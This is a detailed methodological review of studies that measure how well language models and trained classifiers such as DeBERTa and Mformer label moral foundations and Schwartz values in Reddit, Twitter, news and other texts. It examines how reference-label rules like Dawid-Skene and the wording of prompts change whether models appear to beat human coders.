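In an updated version of their paper, Trager and colleagues tested several newer open models on this corpus, scoring them against each of the six coders separately and using the full label scheme with equality, proportionality and thin morality. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, prompted with the definitions in the coding guide, had macro-averaged F1 scores between 0.28 and 0.39 depending on the coder. Other prompts showed the models 10 to 30 examples of one coder's labels so that they could imitate that coder. Whether this worked better than giving the definitions depended on the model and the measure. The results compare models with each other but include no scores for human coders, so they don't show whether a coder would have done better under this harder scheme.

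*Less Is Moral* (Fu and Rizoiu, 2026) reports AUC, the probability that a program ranks a random comment with the label above a random comment without it. The paper's system, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model further trained on moral labels, including some from this corpus, reaches 0.91. A prompting method called MoVa reaches 0.80 without such training, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with a plain prompt reaches 0.63. These results cannot be compared with the coders' 0.59 or 0.43, because AUC needs a graded score for each comment and the coders answered only yes or no.

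## One team, the same corpora and opposite verdicts

In 2025, Maciej Skórski and Alina Landowska published two studies of how well language models find moral foundations in text, and reached opposite conclusions. In July, they concluded in *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* that models miss much of the moral content people find and do worse than a small classifier trained for the task. In August, they concluded in *Beyond Human Judgment* that models generally rank among the top 25 percent of human annotators and miss far less than people do.

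Both studies tested Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, on the Reddit corpus. The table gives its miss rate, which is the share of comments labeled in the reference that the model left unmarked.

| Sonnet 4's miss rate on Reddit | July | August |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 32% | 5% |
| Loyalty | 54% | 9% |
| Sanctity | 70% | 8% |

In July the reference labels came from the any-rater rule, which gave a comment the label if at least one rater marked it. In August they came from Dawid-Skene estimation, a statistical method that infers how reliable each rater is and weights the votes accordingly.

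### How much the prompts and data differed

The August prompt told the model that it was an expert in moral psychology and asked for true or false on each foundation. Skorski and Landowska deliberately left out instructions that might push the model to mark foundations more or less often. The July study used a basic prompt and an "engineered" one, which included instructions to find more of the moral content. The July paper includes neither prompt, so readers can't compare the wording directly.

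In the July results, the engineered prompt lowered Sonnet 4's miss rates by six to nine points, to 26 percent for care, 45 percent for loyalty and 60 percent for sanctity. The differences between the two papers are 27 to 62 points. The prompt had a much larger effect on an older model, Sonnet 3.7. Its miss rate on loyalty fell from 58 to 26 percent, but its false-alarm rate, the share of texts without the label that it marked anyway, rose from 9 to 35 percent. A change of prompt could therefore explain part of the difference on loyalty, but probably not most of the difference on sanctity, where even Sonnet 3.7 missed 43 percent with the engineered prompt.

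The two papers used nearly the same Reddit and Twitter data. Both include 17,885 Reddit comments, and their tweet counts are within about 4 percent of each other. The August study added the news corpus, which does not affect the Reddit figures.

The remaining factor is the reference. The July error rates and label frequencies are enough to work out how Sonnet 4's marks overlapped with the coders'. The figures below are for the basic prompt and are percentages of all Reddit comments.

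| | Care | Loyalty | Sanctity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked by a coder and by Sonnet 4 | 18.1 | 5.2 | 3.0 |
| Marked by a coder only | 8.4 | 5.9 | 6.8 |
| Marked by Sonnet 4 only | 14.1 | 8.9 | 5.8 |

Sonnet 4 marked sanctity in 8.8 percent of the comments. Even if all of those marks were right, a miss rate of 8 percent means it overlooked sanctity in at most another 0.8 percent of comments. If Sonnet 4 answered roughly alike in both studies, the August method must have treated most of the comments in the "coder only" row as having no sanctity. The comments treated this way make up at least 62 percent of all those in which any coder saw sanctity. The same calculation gives at least 41 percent for loyalty and 25 percent for care. Most of the reversal therefore comes from the August method treating many of the coders' marks as mistakes.

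### What the any-rater rule asks of a model

Skórski and Landowska called the any-rater rule standard practice in July, and criticised Bulla and colleagues for handling disagreement differently and for removing ambiguous comments. When the rule is used to compute human baselines, coders can't produce false alarms, because any label a coder applies counts as correct. They can still miss labels that other coders applied, and may miss many. If three coders rate each comment and no more than one of them marks any comment for loyalty, the average coder misses 67 percent of the loyalty comments.

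The July paper has no human baseline, so its miss rates are hard to judge. The 70 percent miss rate for sanctity may be close to an average coder's, since the Reddit coders seem to have rarely found sanctity in the same comments. The model's false alarms are a clearer disadvantage, since the coders have none by construction.

Skórski and Landowska attributed the misses to a conservative bias, saying that models consistently give fewer labels per text than the reference. That holds for Sonnet 4 on Twitter, where its error rates imply about 1.4 labels per tweet against 1.6 in the reference. On Reddit, the same calculation gives about 1.04 labels per comment for Sonnet 4 and 0.96 for the any-rater reference. The model's misses there came from marking different comments than the coders did, and a prompt that asks for more labels does little to fix that.

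OpenAI's smaller models were more sparing. GPT-4o-mini missed 89 percent of loyalty and 90 percent of sanctity on Reddit with the basic prompt. (The Reddit figures for another OpenAI model, o4-mini, under the engineered prompt are identical to those for Claude 3.5 Haiku in every row. This looks like a copying error, and it is best to ignore them.)

### The comparison with DeBERTa

DeBERTa is a small language model from Microsoft that researchers usually train further on labelled examples. Skórski and Landowska trained one version on four fifths of the Reddit corpus and tested it on the rest. They trained another on Twitter and tested it on Reddit, to see how well the training carried over. The table gives F1 scores on Reddit under the any-rater rule.

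| | DeBERTa trained on Reddit | DeBERTa trained on Twitter | Sonnet 4, basic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Fairness | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Loyalty | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Authority | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sanctity | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.33 |

DeBERTa leads Sonnet 4 by an average of 13 points when trained on the same corpus, but by only about 3 when trained on the other corpus, with the two practically level on care and loyalty. So roughly three quarters of the advantage comes from having seen labelled Reddit comments. Some of that is probably familiarity with how people write on Reddit, and some is familiarity with these coders and the any-rater rule. DeBERTa learned from thousands of examples what at least one of the coders was likely to mark, whereas Sonnet 4 was presumably asked the different question of which foundations a comment expresses.

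DeBERTa also produces a graded score, so the researcher has to choose the cut-off above which a label applies. The July tables mix cut-offs. For loyalty, the error-rate columns show that DeBERTa missed 20 percent of the comments, but the recall of 0.64 in the same row implies that it missed 36 percent. If Skórski and Landowska chose the cut-offs using the test comments, the F1 scores are slightly too high, but DeBERTa's lead does not depend on this. At the cut-off used for its F1 score, DeBERTa found 64 percent of the loyalty comments, with a false-alarm rate of about 9 percent, estimated from its precision. Sonnet 4 found 47 percent, with a false-alarm rate of 10 percent.

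The July study gives a research team good reason to train a classifier if the team already has thousands of labels from a set of coders and wants more like them. It is much weaker evidence about whether the language models misread the comments.

### Dawid-Skene estimation step by step

In the August study, the team tried to avoid any fixed rule for turning votes into a label. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, devised their method for patient records, where several observers may record different answers and the patient's "true" response is unknown. The method starts with a rough guess at the true responses, uses it to estimate each observer's error rates, then uses those rates to update the guess, and repeats.

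1. Give each text a starting probability of having the label, for example the share of its raters who marked it.
2. Estimate the prevalence, meaning how common the label is, as the average of these probabilities.
3. Build an error table for each rater. For a yes/no label it has two entries that matter: the hit rate (how often the rater marks texts that have the label) and the false-alarm rate. Since the truth is uncertain, a text with probability 0.8 counts as 0.8 of a text with the label and 0.2 of a text without it.
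4. Recalculate each text's probability, called its posterior. Start with the odds given by the prevalence. For each rater who marked the text, multiply the odds by the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate. For each rater who didn't, multiply by the miss rate divided by one minus the false-alarm rate.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the numbers settle.

Suppose that 10 percent of texts express loyalty, and that three coders each mark half of these and wrongly mark 5 percent of the others. Each coder who marks a text multiplies the odds that it expresses loyalty by 0.50 / 0.05, or 10, and each coder who doesn't mark it multiplies them by 0.50 / 0.95, or 0.53. If only one of the three marks a text, the odds are (0.10 / 0.90) × 10 × 0.53 × 0.53, or about 0.31, which is a probability of 24 percent.

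We can then add a language model that correctly marks 90 percent of the loyalty texts and wrongly marks 15 percent of the others. The odds that a text is a loyalty text are multiplied by 6 if the model marks it and by 0.12 if it doesn't.

| Coders who marked the text | Coders alone | Model did not mark it | Model marked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 0.2% | 9% |
| One of three | 24% | 3% | 65% |
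| Two of three | 85% | 41% | 97% |
| All three | 99% | 93% | 99.9% |

The method then uses these probabilities to update the error tables. In an illustration with four texts, the model and two coders marked the first, the model and one coder marked the second, only the model marked the third, and only one coder marked the fourth. The texts' probabilities of containing loyalty are 0.97, 0.65, 0.09 and 0.03, which add up to an expected 1.74 texts with loyalty. A coder who marked the first and fourth texts found 1.00 of these, a hit rate of 57 percent. The model found 1.71, a hit rate of 98 percent. The fourth text adds only 0.03 to the total, so marking it barely raised the coder's hit rate and leaving it blank barely lowered the model's. Four texts are far too few for a real estimate.

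The method has advantages over majority voting, which counts every mark equally even though a mark from a coder who rarely marks anything should count for more than one from a coder who marks half the corpus. *Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus* and its Reddit successor both told coders to keep to their own judgment, so the coders' error patterns should differ. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends Dawid-Skene when each annotator has systematic biases.

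Skorski and Landowska fitted the same kind of model in one optimisation of 2,000 steps, with prior assumptions about the prevalence and the error tables. They scored each rater by balanced accuracy.

### The August results

By this measure the models usually landed in the top quarter of the raters. Besides Sonnet 4, the study tested two open-weight models, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick. Kozminski University, Landowska's employer, reports in its account of the study, *Does AI have a “better conscience” than we do?*, that the average annotator overlooks moral content in more than half of the texts that have it. The models overlook it two to four times less often, depending on the foundation, but their false-alarm rates are slightly higher than people's.

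Balanced accuracy favours a rater who marks a rare label generously, as with the invented sanctity counts earlier. In the loyalty example, the model scores 0.88 and the coder 0.73, although in 1,000 texts the model would make 145 errors and the coder only 95. A "slightly higher" false-alarm rate can therefore add more errors than a much lower miss rate removes.

The models' percentiles were low for judging whether a text has any moral content, probably partly because false alarms accumulate across the five foundations. A model that wrongly marks any one of them in a non-moral text has wrongly called the text moral. In the July data, Sonnet 4's false-alarm rates on Reddit ranged from 6 percent for sanctity to 20 percent for fairness, but it marked at least one foundation in 37 percent of the comments in which no coder marked any. With the engineered prompt, this rose to 63 percent. A researcher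 who only wants to separate moral from non-moral comments therefore has less reason to rely on the August ranking than one who wants to identify a particular foundation.

The percentiles are also coarse on Reddit, where there are only six coders. Overtaking one coder moves a model by about 17 percentile points, and a model must beat at least five of the six to place in the top quarter. The ranking is finer on Twitter, which has 23 coders. The news corpus has 654 crowdworkers, but each supplied only about 110 ratings on average. For a rare foundation, a worker's error rates are therefore estimated from a handful of passages and depend heavily on the method's prior assumptions.

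Content filters affected fewer than 1 percent of the texts for the models in the main comparison. In side experiments, Microsoft's Azure service for OpenAI models refused about 10 percent of the tweets because of abusive or sexual language. A study that dropped these tweets would lose some of its most strongly moral texts.

### The model as one of the raters

Skorski and Landowska entered the model into the estimation as an additional rater, so its votes help determine the truth against which it is scored. This is legitimate if the assumptions of the Dawid-Skene method hold, because the method uses every coder's votes in the same way and can estimate all the raters' error rates together. But the model has more influence than a coder because it labels every comment, while the average Reddit coder labelled 57 percent of them. As the table of probabilities shows, its vote can also settle cases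 where the coders are split, and these cases account for the difference between the July and August verdicts.

On news, the model influences the estimate even more, because the estimate for most segments is based on only one crowdworker and the model. Each worker highlighted only the assigned foundation, so an analysis that counts the other foundations as a "no" records misses for foundations the worker was never asked about. The high human miss rates on news are therefore weak evidence about what people notice.

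The method's central assumption is that raters err independently once the true label is fixed, so it counts two raters who agree as two separate pieces of evidence. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) describes a case where this fails. Three language models vote on a yes/no label. Two of them share much of their training data and tend to make the same mistakes, while the third behaves differently. A method that assumes independence picks the wrong label, even when it is given the exact error rates of all three models. The same thing could happen in a moral corpus if the estimation included several language models, or if a model and some of the coders responded to the same surface cues, for example by marking sanctity wherever a religious word appears.

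Dependence can also make the model look worse than it is. Suppose nearly all the coders catch the obvious loyalty comments and miss the subtle ones. Their votes are then consistent with only the obvious comments expressing loyalty, so a model that correctly marks the subtle ones is scored as raising false alarms. To deal with this, an extension of Dawid-Skene called GLAD gives each text its own difficulty. Differences between topics cause a similar problem. In *Quantifying Annotator Reliability in Moral Classification of Texts*, Ren argues that the reliability and bias of moral coders vary by topic as well as by person, whereas Dawid-Skene gives each rater one error table for the whole corpus.

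With so few ratings per text, the data allow only a limited check of the assumption that raters' errors are independent. Three raters can produce eight patterns of yes and no, and because the shares of these patterns must add up to one, only seven can vary freely. From those seven numbers, the method estimates seven unknowns, which are the label's prevalence and two error rates for each rater. A single trio therefore provides no extra information to show whether the raters' errors are linked. Comparing estimates across different trios of the six coders would help.

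A more direct remedy is to estimate the truth for each comment from the coders alone, score the model against that estimate, and score each coder against an estimate from the other coders. Bulla and colleagues did something close to this with simpler references, and GPT-4 still outscored the average coder on everyday Reddit comments. So it is fairly likely that Sonnet 4 would also outscore the average Reddit coder if its labels weren't used to estimate the truth, but it is much less clear whether it would stay in the top quarter.

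### Whether people overlook moral content

Kozminski University's account describes the human misses as blind spots and suggests that models can detect moral signals that tired or distracted people overlook. It also mentions that Skórski and Landowska are developing Moralytics, a platform for measuring how AI systems handle moral content, which gives them some stake in the subject. Coders looking for five foundations in thousands of comments may well get tired and miss some. But a high estimated miss rate is not direct evidence of this, because low agreement between coders who apply labels sparingly can produce the same figure.

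Suppose two coders each mark loyalty in 50 of 1,000 comments, and 10 of the comments they mark are the same. One explanation is that 250 comments express loyalty, and each coder misses 80 percent of them but marks no others. Another is that only 10 comments express loyalty, and each coder misses 10 percent of them and wrongly marks 41 others. Both explanations predict almost exactly the observed counts. Adding raters can show which is right, but only if the raters' errors are independent. Adding a model that readily labels comments as loyalty may shift the estimate towards the first explanation.

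Both explanations also assume that each comment either expresses loyalty or does not. Dawid-Skene cannot represent a comment that reasonable people read differently. With 20 coders like those in the example above, a text that four mark has a 4 percent probability of expressing loyalty, and one that six mark has a 93 percent probability. In the second case, the method treats the other 14 coders as mistaken. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) found the same tendency in two sets of safety ratings of chatbot conversations, where raters often differ. Dawid-Skene assigned more than 99 percent confidence to one label for 92 percent of the items in one set and 98 percent in the other. The probabilities from Skorski and Landowska's approach are better understood as uncertainty about a single right answer than as the inherent human disagreement they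 say it captures. If Hoover and colleagues are right that moral labels have no objective criterion, some texts have no single right answer.

Deciding whether the people or the model erred requires a judgment from outside the vote. Skorski and Landowska report an expert check of texts in which only the model had marked moral content. This is a sensible way to test whether some apparent false alarms are really human oversights, but it is one-sided evidence on who misses more. Each time the expert agrees with the model, a false alarm becomes a human miss, but no text in the sample could turn out to be a miss by the model, because the model had marked them all. The check also excludes texts that neither side marked.

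*A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) found the same limitation in a related task, sorting arguments by type. Reviewers checked the cases where a model's label differed from the annotators'. The annotators were wrong in 13 of 31 such cases for GPT-4o and 10 of 35 for OpenAI's o3-mini, so most of the disagreements were still the models' errors. The study also warned that nobody had looked for mistakes in the labels on which the model and the annotators agreed. Such mistakes would count against the model.

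A fairer test of moral labels would give several experts a mix of texts that only the model marked, texts that only coders marked, and texts that neither marked, without telling them who had marked what. The Reddit comments that only coders marked would be the most informative, because the July study counts all of them as misses by the model, while the August study must count many of them as mistakes by the coders.

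## How the prompt and the label scheme change the match

A model's score on the same texts and reference labels can change a good deal with the wording of the question and the labels it can choose from. In the first tests of GPT models on moral foundations, researchers asked about one foundation at a time. Rathje, Mirea and colleagues (2024), in *GPT is an effective tool for multilingual psychological text analysis*, gave GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo 16,123 comments from the Reddit corpus. They sent each comment once per foundation, with a short definition of the foundation and a request to answer 1 for yes or 0 for no.

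Accuracy was between 0.90 and 0.98 for every foundation, mostly because coders leave each label off most comments. F1 was 0.53 for GPT-4 and 0.50 for GPT-4 Turbo on care, but only 0.19 and 0.14 on purity and 0.17 and 0.13 on proportionality. Rathje and colleagues suggested that GPT may struggle with complex or hard-to-define constructs. A BERT model (a small, older language model) trained on the Reddit labels did better than GPT, but one trained on tweets did worse on several foundations, much like the DeBERTa comparison in the previous section.

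### Asking for all the labels at once

In *MoVa*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that much of this weakness came from asking about each foundation separately. They compared two prompts, working mainly with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.

- The one-by-one prompt asks "Does the following text express the moral foundation of", followed by the name of one foundation, and requests a 1 or a 0. Five foundations take five requests.
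- The joint prompt opens with "You will receive a piece of morality-related text" and lists all five foundations, each with its vice, as in "Care/Harm". It tells the model to go through the list, decide whether the text involves each one, and fill in a form with five ones or zeros.

Chen and colleagues report that, on Reddit data, the joint prompt raised F1 from 0.21 to 0.43 for authority and from 0.14 to 0.38 for sanctity. The starting figures seem to come from Rathje's study (0.14 is GPT-4 Turbo's score on purity), so the model changed along with the prompt. With GPT-4o-mini on both prompts, F1 rose from 0.17 to 0.43 for authority and from 0.26 to 0.38 for sanctity. The gain for authority is slightly larger than reported, and the gain for sanctity is half as large.

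The reference labels may also differ between the two studies. An appendix to *MoVa* describes a majority rule, but the label frequencies it lists are the any-rater frequencies that Nguyen and colleagues published. If *MoVa* used the any-rater rule, every foundation would have been more common and a high F1 easier to reach.

### Why joint labelling helps

Chen and colleagues thought that the joint prompt works because moral labels tend to occur together, so a decision about one helps with the next. To test this, they adapted a machine-learning method called a classifier chain, in which each classifier receives the text and the earlier classifiers' labels. They kept the one-by-one prompt but added the model's labels for the other four foundations from its answers to the joint prompt. The table gives GPT-4o-mini's F1 on Reddit, with the second column averaged over three orderings of the labels.

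| | One by one | One by one, with the other four labels |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| Fairness | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| Loyalty | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Authority | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| Sanctity | 0.26 | 0.35 |

The extra labels clearly help, bringing the one-by-one prompt about level with the joint one. It is less clear that they help by showing which foundations go together. In the human labels for the three main corpora, correlations between pairs of foundations range from 0.12 to 0.24. With correlations that low, the other four labels together could account for only about 8 percent of the variation in authority, which seems too little to explain the rise in F1 from 0.17 to 0.47.

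The extra labels may also indicate how readily to mark a foundation, or what the alternatives are. Listing loyalty and fairness beside "authority", for example, shows roughly where that term stops, which the model would otherwise have to infer. A change in how readily the model marks foundations can't be the whole explanation, because the joint prompt also gave significantly higher AUC, which depends only on how the model ranks the texts. A useful control would supply four labels from a different comment. If the gain survived, co-occurrence would not be the cause.

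The two prompts differ in wording as well as in the number of labels. The joint prompt uses "involves", which is looser than "expresses", and opens with a statement that the text concerns morality. Bulla and colleagues instead used a two-step prompt, first asking GPT-4 whether the comment was moral at all. When Chen and colleagues reworded the joint prompt to ask which foundations were "relevant", AUC changed by at most 0.01, but they report no test without the opening statement about morality.

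Joint labelling does not help every kind of system. Nguyen and colleagues built the classifier Mformer from five copies of the small language model RoBERTa, each trained on one moral foundation. When they trained a single model to give all five labels, its AUC was 11 to 19 percent lower. A classifier trained on thousands of examples learns the boundaries of each label from those examples, so it has less need of the other labels.

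### Definitions, examples and requested reasons

Chen and colleagues then added definitions of the foundations, up to five labelled examples, or lists of moral words to the joint prompt. None of these significantly raised AUC across the three main corpora. GPT-4o-mini's training text probably already included many discussions of moral foundations theory, so the definitions added little new information.

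Asking the model for a reason before each label made the results significantly worse. Chen and colleagues conclude that judging moral relevance may not need analytical reasoning, but they tested only single-clause reasons, and the model was following examples whose reasons someone had evidently written to fit the labels. A model that imitates such reasons learns to justify labels even when they are odd. One example comment mentions a person dying of a disease, but the reference label assigns it no moral foundation, and the reason given is that nothing in the text relates to care.

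The scoring may also have penalised answers that came after written reasons. AUC uses the probability that the model assigns to each digit. Once a model has written that a text has nothing to do with loyalty, it assigns nearly all the probability to zero, so clear and borderline cases get nearly the same score. The result is therefore weak evidence about newer models that reason at length before they answer.

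### Prompted models against trained classifiers

*MoVa* covers thirteen labelled datasets and three psychological questionnaires. Eight of these datasets use moral foundations, and the table compares the joint prompt with Mformer on seven of them. The AUC figures are from *MoVa*, and the F1 figures are from a later rerun by Fu and Rizoiu. Mformer was trained on data from only the first three datasets.

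| Texts | Raters | AUC: MoVa | Mformer | F1: MoVa | Mformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | Trained coders | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| Reddit comments | Trained coders | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| News sentences | Crowdworkers | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Debate arguments | Two experts | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Social Chemistry rules of thumb | Crowdworkers | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
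| Moral Integrity Corpus rules of thumb | Crowdworkers | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Vignettes written by experts | About 30 per vignette | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.52 |

Mformer matches the human labels better than the prompted model on the three corpora it trained on. The prompted model does better on the rules of thumb and the vignettes, and the two are about level on the debate arguments, which are longer than the other texts. Whether Mformer trained on a corpus explains this pattern much better than the type of rater does, since each system does better on some crowdworker labels.

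Training on more examples only partly closes the gap on unfamiliar texts. Chen and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini on 30,000 labelled examples, at an estimated cost of $39. On the four unfamiliar datasets, the trained model beat Mformer in 17 of 20 comparisons (five foundations on each dataset), but prompting the model without this training was still the best method in 12. Training on only 50 or 300 examples often made the model worse than no training. Fu and Rizoiu's 2026 trained system has a higher F1 than Mformer on all four datasets but scores one to six points lower than the joint prompt on three of them.

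GPT-4o-mini ranked the vignettes almost perfectly (AUC 0.96), but its F1 was only 0.69. Each vignette describes a violation of a single foundation. If the model never missed the intended one, an F1 of 0.69 would mean that it marked nearly two foundations per vignette. With a plain prompt, the larger Qwen model (32 billion parameters) ranked the vignettes less well (AUC 0.88) but had a higher F1 (0.79), presumably because it marked fewer extra foundations.

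The foundations that look hardest also differ between AUC and F1. On Reddit, GPT-4o-mini's AUC with the joint prompt is lowest for fairness, at 0.74, and is 0.82 for both loyalty and sanctity. Sanctity looks worst by F1, but it is only about a third as common as fairness in these comments. Rare labels probably explain some of the weakness that Rathje's team attributed to complex constructs.

The eighth dataset has longer passages, which crowdworkers labelled as following a foundation, opposing it or having nothing to do with it. The joint prompt reached an accuracy of 0.91 on edited versions of passages written by language models, but only 0.60 on passages from a collection of short moral stories. On those stories, it still did better than two models trained for the task.

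### Schwartz values, cooperation and common rules

A prompted model can switch to another theory when the list of labels changes, whereas Mformer would need new training data. The other five datasets test three more schemes, which are Schwartz values, morality as cooperation and common morality. Morality as cooperation treats morals as solutions to problems of living together and names seven of them: family, group, reciprocity, heroism, deference, fairness and property. Common morality is the philosopher Bernard Gert's list of ten rules, such as "do not kill" and "do not deceive".

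| Scheme | Texts | Raters | Rival method | Result for the prompted models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz values | 5,270 arguments | Crowdworkers | BERT trained on US arguments | Ahead, with a best F1 of 0.44 on US arguments |
| Schwartz values | 4,472 answers by language models | Crowdworkers | Two trained models | Behind on familiar sources, ahead on a new one (accuracy 0.87) |
| Schwartz values | 21,374 short scenarios (ValueNet) | Crowdworkers | Trained BERT, accuracy 0.61 | DeepSeek-V3 0.64, GPT-4o-mini 0.60 |
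| Cooperation | 2,436 passages on 60 societies | Three coders, two of them authors of the source study | Word counts with logistic regression | Ahead on six of seven labels by F1 |
| Common morality | 1,767 dilemmas | Crowdworkers | Random guessing | Ahead on nearly every rule |

The baselines get weaker further down the table. Beating a trained BERT on Schwartz values is impressive for a model that saw no labelled examples, but beating random guesses on common morality shows only that the model has some grasp of the rules.

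GPT-4o-mini too often connected scenarios to Schwartz values. The ValueNet labels record whether a scenario supports a value, opposes it or is unrelated to it, and the model recognised only 43 percent of the unrelated scenarios. It showed a similar tendency when Chen and colleagues gave it questionnaire items that psychologists use to measure people's values, each written to measure a single value. The model found the intended value every time, but it added at least one more on 17 of the 40 Schwartz items, compared with 12 of the 42 cooperation items and 4 of the 30 moral foundations items.

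Chen and colleagues treat these extra labels as a sign that the items measure more than they should, and suggest rewording the items. Most of the added Schwartz values are next to the intended one on the circle, such as power beside achievement or conformity beside tradition. The theory predicts overlap between neighbours, so the model's additions may be reasonable. In a labelled corpus, however, they would count as false positives.

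Definitions did help on the cooperation scheme. The joint prompt with definitions had the best F1 on four of the seven labels, and the same prompt without them was best on two. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because the concepts are more complex, or because the model had seen less text about this theory. The model's lead over word counts largely disappears in AUC, where word counts are ahead on family (0.89 to 0.85) and about level on heroism.

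The lowest F1 for cooperation, 0.08 on fairness, is mostly due to the cut-off. Chen and colleagues set every method to mark the top 5 percent of the 2,436 passages, or about 122, but only seven have the fairness label, so even a perfect ranking would have scored 0.11. An F1 of 0.08 means that the model found about five of the seven. The cut-off explains less of the low score on the group label, where a perfect ranking would have scored 0.74. The best prompt reached 0.25, which means it found about 24 of the 72 passages with that label.

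F1 scores on the common morality labels also need to be compared with chance. On clear-cut dilemmas, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.79 for neglecting a duty and 0.69 for killing. But crowdworkers saw a neglected duty in 63 percent of those dilemmas and a killing in 8 percent, so random guessing at those rates would score about 0.63 and 0.08. The model therefore improves on chance far more for killing. Its lowest F1 was 0.41, for disabling someone. On the ambiguous dilemmas, DeepSeek-V3 did no better than chance at identifying actions that deprive someone of pleasure.

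### Three disagreements

*MoVa* prints several cases where the model and the raters differed, and these appear to have different causes. One is a rule of thumb from the Moral Integrity Corpus: "People should be free to choose their preferred relationships." The model labeled it as liberty, a sixth foundation in some versions of the theory, but the crowdworkers' label did not include it. The sentence nearly defines liberty, so the most likely explanation is a faulty reference label. Nguyen and colleagues had already doubted the labels in this corpus, where "It's wrong to fight in an unjust war" is not labeled as fairness.

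In one dilemma, someone who promised their grandfather to look after his dog turns out to be allergic and finds it a new home. The annotators labelled this a failure of duty, and GPT-4o-mini did not. The labels differ because the labelling task requires a moral judgement about whether finding the dog a good home satisfies the promise, not because of a misreading.

In the third case, an old travel account reports that adultery is rare among the Laplanders. The model, which had the definitions, marked it as family, and the coders did not. Chen and colleagues suspect that the coders left the label off because of the archaic phrase "conjugal tye". But the theory of morality as cooperation bases its family label on duties to kin, and spouses are not usually kin. The coders may have been applying the theory while the model used the everyday meaning of "family".

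### Where a comparison with people is possible

Nearly all of these results compare one program with another. The joint prompt scores 0.52 on Social Chemistry and Mformer scores 0.43, but without a human baseline we can't tell whether either is better than a typical crowdworker.

Bulla and colleagues computed how closely human raters agree with one another on Reddit comments. Several other datasets would allow the same comparison if their makers released each rater's labels. The tweets, the arguments labelled for Schwartz values, the cooperation passages and the common-morality dilemmas have at least three raters per text, and the vignettes have about 30. The debate arguments have only two, enough to compare one expert with the other. Most of the news segments have a single rating, so they don't allow this comparison.

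*MoVa* includes a human score only for liberty in the Moral Integrity Corpus, where the corpus's makers reported an F1 of 0.32 for human annotators. GPT-4o-mini reached 0.55 and DeepSeek-V3 0.53, close to two models trained on the corpus (0.54 and 0.58). This counts as parity with humans by the definition used here, but the human score is very low, since random guessing would score 0.19. If the annotators marked liberty about as often as the reference does, their chance-corrected agreement with it was only about 0.16.

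ValueNet allows a rougher comparison, which is less favourable to the models. Two crowdworkers who labelled the same scenario agreed 64.9 percent of the time. DeepSeek-V3 matched the final label 64 percent of the time, three points above the trained BERT. An ordinary crowdworker would probably match the final label more often than DeepSeek-V3 did, because that label combines four workers' answers and is easier to match than one worker's.

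## Schwartz values in social media posts: the same ratings scored two ways

Most of the Schwartz labels in the previous section recorded whether a text expresses a value, not how strongly. Two 2025 papers with five authors in common use a dataset in which people also rated strength, for all nineteen values of the refined theory. *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2025) collected the ratings and found that off-the-shelf GPT-4o agreed with people less than people agreed with one another. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with most of the same ratings and found that it came closer to the average rating than a single person usually does.

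### Collecting the posts and the ratings

In May 2024, Epstein and colleagues recruited 281 X users in the United States, roughly matched to the population by age, ethnicity, gender and party. The users installed a browser extension that copied 265,442 posts from their feeds. The researchers removed duplicates, non-English posts, private or deleted posts, and replies without their context, which left 142,652 posts. GPT-4o then screened these in three passes.

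- It rated how comprehensible each post was from 0 to 3, and the team kept only those that scored 3, about 63 percent.
- It flagged 1,937 posts as unsuitable for the workplace, which the team removed.
- It rated each remaining post from 0 to 6 on all nineteen values. For each user and each value, the team then drew a post that GPT-4o had scored 4 or higher, so that rare values would appear often enough to study.

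The raters were 1,079 American crowdworkers, who labelled 30 posts each. The paper reports 32,370 annotations in total, covering 5,211 posts with a median of six raters per post. Each annotation covers nineteen values, so the dataset holds over 600,000 scores.

Rating nineteen values one by one would have been slow, so raters started with broad categories, such as self-transcendence (concern for others) and self-enhancement (status and success). They went on to the values within a category only if they thought the post expressed that category. The values in skipped categories presumably counted as 0.

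Before starting, raters practised on four invented posts and could not move on until they chose the right answer. They then took a screening test with four posts that clearly did or did not express one of two values, self-directed action or "face" (protecting one's public image). They needed at least two right answers to continue. The test was easy to pass: if each post amounted to a yes-or-no question, someone guessing at random would pass 69 percent of the time. The test and two attention checks probably removed the least attentive workers, but they give little assurance that the rest understood all nineteen values.

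### How the screening could affect the comparison

The third pass makes it harder for GPT-4o to match people's ratings. A post entered the dataset because GPT-4o had given some value a high score, and some high scores are overestimates. The table shows people's average ratings for posts where GPT-4o had scored the value 4 or more, and for the other posts.

| People's average rating (0 to 6) | GPT-4o scored 4 or more | GPT-4o scored lower |
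|---|---|---|
| Preservation of nature | 3.08 | 0.47 |
| Caring | 2.55 | 1.24 |
| Achievement | 1.25 | 0.52 |
| Humility | 1.43 | 1.35 |
| Dominance | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Average of all 19 values | 1.57 | 0.72 |

For every value, people's average rating in the first column was below 4, the lowest rating GPT-4o had given those posts. GPT-4o still detected the values to some degree, since people's ratings were significantly higher in that column for eighteen of the nineteen values. The exception was humility, which people saw about equally often whether or not GPT-4o had found it. GPT-4o would probably look better on a random sample of posts, which would contain fewer of these overestimates.

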